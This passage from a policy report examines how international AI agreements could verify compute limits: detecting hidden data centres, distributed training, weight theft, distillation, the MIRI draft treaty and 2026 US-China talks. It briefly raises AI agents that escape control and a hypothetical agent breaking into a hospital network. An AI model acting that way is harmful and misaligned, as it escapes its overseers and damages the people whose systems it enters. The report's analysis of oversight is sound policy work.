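Electricity use also makes large sites easier to find than small ones. AI chips draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility's records would show a steady 13-megawatt load, and a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at only 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for investigators to realistically check. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres of at least 1 megawatt at about 1,300 to 30,000. A load of 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among those of millions of ordinary businesses.

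Other industries also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. An average mine could be mistaken for a site with almost 60,000 H100s if electricity use were the only evidence.

The limit of about 10 megawatts for satellite detection rests largely on one test, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, because a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. An intelligence agency with better images might do much better.

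As far as anyone knows, none of the sites in this test was deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think they cannot rule out that a state trying to conceal its work could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Insiders can reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

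1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

With 20 insiders it falls to 18 per cent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a government can prevent that by threatening all of them at once. Still, large projects clearly face a greater risk from their own staff than small ones do.

### Ten methods and the cooperation they need

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, grouped by whose cooperation the verifier needs. A state can use the first five without the suspected state's approval ("national technical means"), the next three require access to that state's sites, and the last two require agreements with the countries that make the chips.

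| Method | Cooperation needed | What it can reveal | Support from later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | None | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Good above 10 MW, poor below |
| Whistleblowers | None | Any project with enough staff | Good in other fields |
| Energy monitoring | None, but utility records help | Large, steady loads | Good for large sites, with many lookalikes |
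| Customs data | None | Unexplained imports of chips | Mixed, because smugglers mislabel goods |
| Financial intelligence | None | Payments from hidden buyers | Promising |
| Data-centre inspections | Host state | Chips, logs and seals | Good if inspectors test the hardware |
| Chip-factory inspections | Host state | Number and design of new chips | Good |
| Developer inspections | Host state | Code, training records, staff accounts | Plausible but little tried |
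| Chip location tracking | Chip-making countries | Where chips are | Good for honest owners' chips |
| Chip-based reporting | Chip-making countries | Forbidden uses | Weak, with no proven product |

Later work most strongly supports inspecting chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for leading chips is not currently realistic. Inspectors at these few sites could count new chips before anyone could hide them, but they could not count the millions already sold.

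Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistleblowers first among eight measures against covert projects. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state that runs a secret data centre would probably pay no penalty, so another government would have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

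Wasil and colleagues recognise that a government can stop its employees from contacting a verifier, so they propose regular face-to-face interviews. The government would have to let the interviewers in, so the method would then depend partly on its cooperation.

The smuggling cases suggest that financial intelligence is more useful than customs data for detecting smuggling. Hsu labeled his chips as adapters and ordinary servers on shipping documents, so customs records could be misleading. The money was harder to explain, since a shell company with no resources was receiving tens of millions of dollars from abroad. It is unclear whether the transfers led investigators to Hsu or only helped prove the case afterwards. Only two of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence, while six include satellites.

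Energy monitoring can do less than Wasil and colleagues first suggest. They expect that a verifier could estimate a site's FLOP from its electricity use, although they warn that this may reveal only large violations. The verifier would also need to know how hard the chips were working and what type they were, because newer chips do more calculation with the same electricity.

The closest precedent cited for chip-based reporting is Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with its graphics cards. Nvidia accidentally removed the limit from one card model, so the case illustrates the risk of such a control failing better than it illustrates how chip-based reporting would work.

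### Spreading the work over several sites

AI developers have more freedom than uranium enrichers, who need special equipment and a physical material that can be in only one place at a time. Developers can split a training run between distant buildings, reach the same capability with less computation each year, copy a finished model, and train a new model on an old one's answers.

Dividing a run costs time, because the sites have to exchange updates over slower connections. The developers of the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 reported how long each exchange took. It was about 103 seconds when all the sites were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread over three continents. The sites calculated for 38 minutes, or 2,280 seconds, between exchanges. The share of time they spent on useful work was therefore

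2,280 ÷ (2,280 + 103) ≈ 96 per cent in the United States,

2,280 ÷ (2,280 + 469) ≈ 83 per cent worldwide.

At the worldwide rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that takes 29 days on 10,000 H100s in one building would take about 35 days on ten sites of 1,000 each. The six-day delay is small compared with the benefit of using ten buildings that look like supermarkets instead of one with conspicuous cooling towers. The actual delay would probably be longer for a large model, which has more data to exchange. Exchanging updates less often can also make the model learn less from the same amount of calculation.

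Dividing a project among ten sites also gives investigators ten chances to find one. If each site has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, and the chances are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will be found. If a single large building would be less likely than that to be discovered, the developer would do better not to divide the work. In practice the chances are linked, since one supplier or senior engineer may know about all ten sites.

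### A fixed threshold catches less each year

Rules that limit training runs by their total FLOP weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less calculation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a range from five to 14 months. If the halving time is h months, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take

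10²⁵ × 2^(−t/h)

after t months. Today, a developer needs about 800 H100s for a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Halving time | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years | H100s needed for a year-long run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²² | 6 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 35 |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 135 |

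A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, but on the middle estimate it would soon have to watch everyone with 35 or more chips, about five servers' worth. Outside observers have no good way to find a site of that size.

The research behind these savings is also hard to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of those innovations using less computing power than eight H100s provide. He considers a group of chips that small effectively undetectable.

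But the table may overstate what small groups can do. Scher cites evidence that several of the most important innovations have different benefits at small and large scale, and experienced developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. An average from leading models may therefore not apply to a run on 35 chips. Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. Such a cut would slow the decline of the threshold.

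The purpose of the threshold also matters. If a government wants to stop anyone from getting well ahead of the leading models, large runs remain important, because a developer with 100,000 chips benefits from better methods too. If it wants to prevent access to a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, a smaller run that reaches that ability is just as bad as a large one.

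### Copied weights and borrowed answers

A thief who steals a model's weights does not need to train the model. A single server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts and can hold a one-terabyte model in memory. Satellites and electricity meters can help find the data centre that trained such a model, but not the server that runs a stolen copy.

Conditions on who may hold a model's weights have failed quickly before. In February 2023 Meta began to give the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. A developer of a secret model would protect its weights more carefully. RAND has described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from breaking into its network to bribing its staff, so an outsider who wants to verify that the weights are safe has to check defenses against many kinds of attack.

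The best evidence that a model was stolen is in the developer's records of who opened the files and how much data left the building. Investigators might recognise a stolen copy by comparing its answers with the original's, but only if the thief lets others use it. Further training can also weaken the resemblance.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the replies, which doesn't require stealing the stronger model's weights. The developers of s1, a research model from 2025, used 1,000 questions with worked answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. They started from a capable published model, so most of the computation had already taken place elsewhere, and their own training would have counted for very little against a FLOP limit on new runs.

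The original developer can see the requests sent to its model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 requests per account, which a busy honest customer could exceed, so Anthropic had to find links between accounts. That requires data that only the company and its partners hold. These are Anthropic's own claims, and they do not establish how much the three developers' models gained from Claude's answers.

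### How much a hidden project could do

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as thresholds fall. If verifiers cannot find hidden sites, they monitor only the computing power that owners choose to show. A common reply is that a control need not catch everything if it makes large violations slow, costly or likely to attract attention. Wasil and colleagues similarly expect the strengths of one method to cover the weaknesses of another. If three independent methods each have a 40 per cent chance of finding a site, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will find it.

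The reply is convincing for sites of about 100,000 chips. Such a site uses as much electricity as a city and holds chips worth billions of dollars, and many people have to know about it. The case for control is also strong for the largest training runs. Proposed international limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 80 years at a hidden site with 1,000 H100s, or eight years with 10,000.

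Whether 10,000 hidden chips would be found depends on who is hiding them. A company that makes no special effort to conceal them would probably be noticed, but a government with its own power stations and security service might not be. Governments may also have more to gain, which would raise G in the inequality p × L > G. Losing the supply of American chips may be enough to deter a cloud company, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage may accept that loss even if discovery is likely.

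The pessimists are right about sites with 1,000 chips or fewer, as long as the limit is low enough for such a site to exceed it. A thousand H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months, and 80 can perform 10²⁴ in a year. Outside observation adds little at limits this low, so the verifier has to rely on informants and on tracking chips from the factory. The pessimists are also right about stolen weights and borrowed answers at almost any scale, because neither needs a large site and the evidence is mostly in the original developer's records.

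The reply also gets weaker over time. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, then in three years a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could train, in one year, a model as capable as one that takes 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. That is more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

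## Agreements between states that depend on verification

If a chip buyer breaks the United States' conditions, the United States can refuse the next delivery. Two rival states that agree to limit AI development have less to withhold from each other, because each mainly offers its own restraint. Each has to prove its own compliance and verify its rival's, and will probably stop complying if it believes the rival is cheating.

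A pause in AI development by one country alone would achieve little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Their report includes a draft treaty.

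### Deterrence and reassurance

The inequality p × L > G still applies, but L is now largely the loss of the rival's restraint. If one state hides 50 chips, the other can threaten to leave the agreement, but that threat is hard to believe because leaving would do far more harm than the 50 chips, so the agreement needs smaller penalties for small breaches.

Checks also have to reassure the state that is complying. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth B to a state, and that holding back while its rival secretly races ahead would cost it S. If it thinks the rival is cheating with probability q, restraint makes sense only while

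(1 − q) × B > q × S.

If S is nine times B, q has to be below 10 per cent. Now suppose the state starts with a suspicion of 30 per cent, and its checks, which would catch a cheat with probability p, find nothing. Its suspicion falls to

0.3 × (1 − p) ÷ (0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7).

If the checks catch half of all cheating, the suspicion is still about 18 per cent. To bring it below 10 per cent, they have to catch about three cases in four. A much lower chance of detection may deter a cloud company that depends on American chips, so a check that is good enough for an export licence can be too weak for a treaty.

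The checks also have to work without either side trusting the other's equipment. Beijing would have little reason to believe a signed statement from an Nvidia chip, or Washington one from a Huawei chip. If American inspectors brought their own instruments into a Chinese data centre, their hosts would suspect hidden transmitters. The host could instead supply a batch of identical devices, from which the inspectors choose some at random to install and take others home to dismantle. The host then can't rig a device without risking discovery. Each side could also run its own inspections, as the MIRI draft proposes for the United States and China, with a shared technical body to coordinate them. This duplicates work, but neither government has to accept the other's findings.

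### A sequence of commitments

Rival states could begin with steps that reveal little and accept limits only when checks can verify them. Scher and colleagues also favour a staged approach, which they think is closer to how past arms control agreements came about.

**Declarations.** Each government lists its data centres and the chips in them, beginning with the largest. In one version that the MIRI researchers consider, states would declare and centralise all sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. Declaring the biggest sites reveals little, because many are already publicly known. Declaring smaller sites is harder, because a complete Chinese list would include smuggled chips, which could expose their buyers to American penalties. China would have a reason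 to omit those chips unless the United States promised not to use the list to penalise the buyers.

The government that declares first also takes a risk, because the other could adjust its own list to match what the first already seems to know. The two could avoid this by exchanging hashes of their lists before either reveals its list.

**Baseline data.** The governments then exchange serial numbers, details of how the chips are connected, and records of power use and past training runs. Each compares the data with its own intelligence and with sales records. Such a register is also a list of targets, and Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips in known places, where states could more easily disable them if their owner broke the agreement. The owner's military planners could see that as a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

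Inspectors would begin monitoring the largest data centres before any limit applies, so that both sides can learn whether the methods work and how many false alarms they produce. The hosts would risk espionage, but with no limit yet in force, a failed test would not leave anyone exposed to a rival's secret training run. Coverage would be modest at first, since Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large, publicly visible data centres covers about 3 million advanced AI chips, 15 per cent of the world's total.

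**Limits.** Each state now gives up training runs that it could otherwise do, and loses most if its rival cheats. The limit should therefore depend on what the monitoring can miss. An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so for a run of up to a year,

lowest limit that the checks can support ≈ chips in the largest site that could escape notice × 1.25 × 10²² FLOP.

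If verifiers could miss a site with 10,000 H100s, the limit should be no lower than about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To support a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to find every site with more than 800 H100s. These figures assume that a violator uses only one site, so a cautious negotiator would leave some margin. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also fitted its rules to what could be verified, by not banning underground nuclear tests, which were difficult to detect.

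A state that suspects a breach asks for an explanation, then for a visit, and imposes penalties if neither settles the matter. It may have to reveal the basis for its suspicion, for instance by producing a satellite image or risking an informant's exposure. The accused state may have to open a military site to show that nothing prohibited is there.

The time available to respond to a violation depends on how much computation the agreement allows. A site with 100,000 H100s that expelled its inspectors could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, before anyone could negotiate a visit. Low limits therefore require inspectors or instruments that are always on site. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take the same site nearly five months, so a limit that high would leave time for diplomacy.

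### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much more intelligent than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe. Its authors believe that building it with present methods could lead to human extinction, and they would accept a halt lasting decades. Someone who thinks this danger is remote would find the restrictions far too burdensome.

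The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²² FLOP. It also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company finished training in 2024, took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would forbid repeating that training run.

Any group of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. The computing power of 16 H100s is about one forty-seventh of what a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies under BIS's November rule. Their memory totals 1,280 gigabytes, so ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, exceed the memory limit.

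States would have 120 days to gather these groups of chips into declared facilities and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that a state could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them over a network.

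Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kilowatts, as much as 17 American homes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that groups this small will be difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because that many H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even with fast 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. But they also cite evidence that better training methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years 16 unmonitored H100s could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴-FLOP model in 27 days. This is the main reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods and faster chips.

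The checks are extremely intrusive. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China must both give written approval at the site, and either can refuse. The developer must let the technical body's staff examine all the code and training data under supervision. A site with 100,000 H100s could do a run of this size in about four minutes, so it could need over 300 approvals a day if it only did training. The number would be much lower if most of the chips only ran models for users, as the draft intends.

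Verification under the draft would be weakest where cheating is most tempting. Foreign inspectors would have less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, which would rely more on automated checks. Challenge inspections would need approval from an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and both must agree to anything the council initiates. Read on its own, the article containing this rule would let either government block an inspection of itself.

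### How the other designs compare

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report catalogues verification methods, up to a hundred by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. It matches them to goals a government might have, such as letting chips run models for users while preventing large training runs, and leaves negotiators to set the limits. Its most useful idea for an early agreement is that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so a state that refuses inspectors has to wait for that technology to be developed.

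Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, making sure new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding the chips outside them. They consider the first two feasible today because each has a crude fallback. Inspectors can have a monitored chip switched off if they can't tell what it is doing, and can have a factory's production halted if they can't track its chips. If all new chips enter monitored facilities, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. That search has no similar fallback, because inspectors can't switch off a site they haven't found.

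That analysis assumes that each part of the system works as designed. It doesn't address how the United States and China would each know that the other's officials were enforcing the rules at home, or what would happen after a breach. It also covers only specialised AI chips, not ordinary processors or gaming cards. These omissions matter for a treaty between rivals. Switching off every doubtful chip may be technically simple, but a government that earns billions from those chips might prefer to leave the agreement.

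Scher's later paper on research restrictions lists 28 mechanisms for checking work that may leave little physical trace, including interviews with researchers, permanent auditors inside AI companies, and AI programs that read a company's code and report only suspected violations. An auditor would still have to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the program.

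One of Scher's more promising ideas is to review the code of training runs on monitored chips for undeclared methods. A secret team might discover a better method unnoticed on eight H100s, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of it. If the known large clusters are monitored, reviewers could detect the method when the team runs it there. The check fails if the team has its own large secret cluster, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. They would be even more useful for cheating if AI systems could do most research, because a secret project would then need chips but very few scientists who might reveal it.

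| Design | Threshold | Intrusiveness | Time to build | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Left to negotiators | Varies; more access can replace missing technology | Inspections first, new devices later | Depends on the methods chosen |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP monitored, 10²⁴ banned; 16 H100s | Very high | 120 days for the register; two to five years for secure remote checks | Small clusters and some military work |
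| Koopmanschap and Barten | None of their own | High, up to switching chips off | No overall estimate | Hidden sites, especially below 10,000 H100s |
| Scher | Type of research, not FLOP | High for researchers and companies | Interviews soon; checks on chip use need development | Experiments on a few chips |

The table's figure of two to five years comes from a CNAS report that the MIRI researchers cite. It is broadly in line with the Oxford Martin group's estimate of five years.

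A higher threshold would be easier to check. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which Koopmanschap and Barten also compare, would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A secret run of that size would need a very large site or several sizeable ones. But if training methods keep improving threefold each year, then three years from now about 3,000 hidden H100s could train an equally capable model in a year. A high threshold can therefore give rivals a few years of restraint that they can verify, and time to build the tools for checking a lower one. This seems more realistic for a first agreement than a threshold of 16 chips, but it would not satisfy the MIRI researchers, who fear that a dangerous model could appear well before training reached that limit.

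### Chips in exchange for verification

Besides restraining itself, the United States could ease chip exports to China in return for inspections. China would then risk losing that supply if it cheated. The MIRI draft applies this idea to every state. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

A buyer could accept the chips, expel the inspectors and keep everything it had received. With 100,000 H200s it could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, two and a half times the computation used to train Grok 4. Delivering the chips in instalments discourages this only while deliveries remain. A buyer due 500,000 chips in five equal yearly deliveries would forfeit 400,000 if it expelled the inspectors after the first delivery, but none if it waited until after the last.

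The seller can reduce this problem by continuing deliveries indefinitely and making each one depend on the latest inspection. If chips stay useful for about five years, a buyer needs 100,000 replacements a year to maintain a stock of 500,000. Chip-making machines are more dangerous to export because a factory can produce chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, sales of these machines therefore have no presumption of approval, even between members, and the council can cap chip production.

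An exchange also requires a buyer that wants the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for H200s while China develops its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought those chips were probably many years behind. If he is right about both, an offer of more H200s would secure little access for inspectors. An offer of Blackwell chips might secure more, but a buyer that cheated could also do more with them. President Trump has moved away from such an offer, telling reporters on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

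Inspection can expose secrets. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility and requires a log of who looked at what. But an engineer who has read the code can still remember the idea behind it, and Scher notes that valuable methods are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. If American companies are ahead, they have more to lose from equal access than Chinese companies do. Counting chips avoids most of this risk. Programs that review code and report only whether it passes would also reduce it, but both governments would first have to trust the programs.

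Exports therefore make a better reward for the early stages than for the later ones. A Chinese data centre could let inspectors count its H200s without revealing any code, and the United States could approve replacements as long as the count was right. China would probably refuse to reveal training code in return for chips it seems reluctant to buy.

### What governments and companies have agreed

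People inside the AI industry, as well as its critics, have called for a slower pace. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

The second step has the same verification problem as a treaty. OpenAI would slow down only if it could see Anthropic doing so, and an evaluator who reports only to Anthropic can't give OpenAI that evidence. The evaluators would have to report to both companies or to a body that both trust. They might confirm, for instance, that neither company had started a training run above an agreed size.

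Two weeks after the essay, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. China's foreign ministry also confirmed a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

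Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In a November speech quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), he said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging testing methods could help both sides later agree on what to measure, but it does not commit either to a limit.

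The incident channel could produce the first evidence that each side can check for itself. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital's records might show the intrusion, and Beijing could see whether Washington had reported it. An accident that stayed inside an American laboratory would leave no such evidence in China. Triolo says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

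Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne mentions no way to check this, and it would be hard to devise one. A weapon can look the same whether an officer or software approves each strike, and an inspector who watched an officer press a button would not learn whether the officer had any real choice.

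Trump also announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reports that no details followed on what the guardrails would contain, when they would begin or how they would apply. Trump had previously opposed regulating AI for fear of helping China. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

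The two governments have not yet reached the first stage of the sequence above. Neither has publicly promised to declare its chips, admit inspectors or limit a training run. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which makes restraint less attractive to both countries.

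The dispute over chips is making any exchange harder. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed BIS's rule on remote access, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
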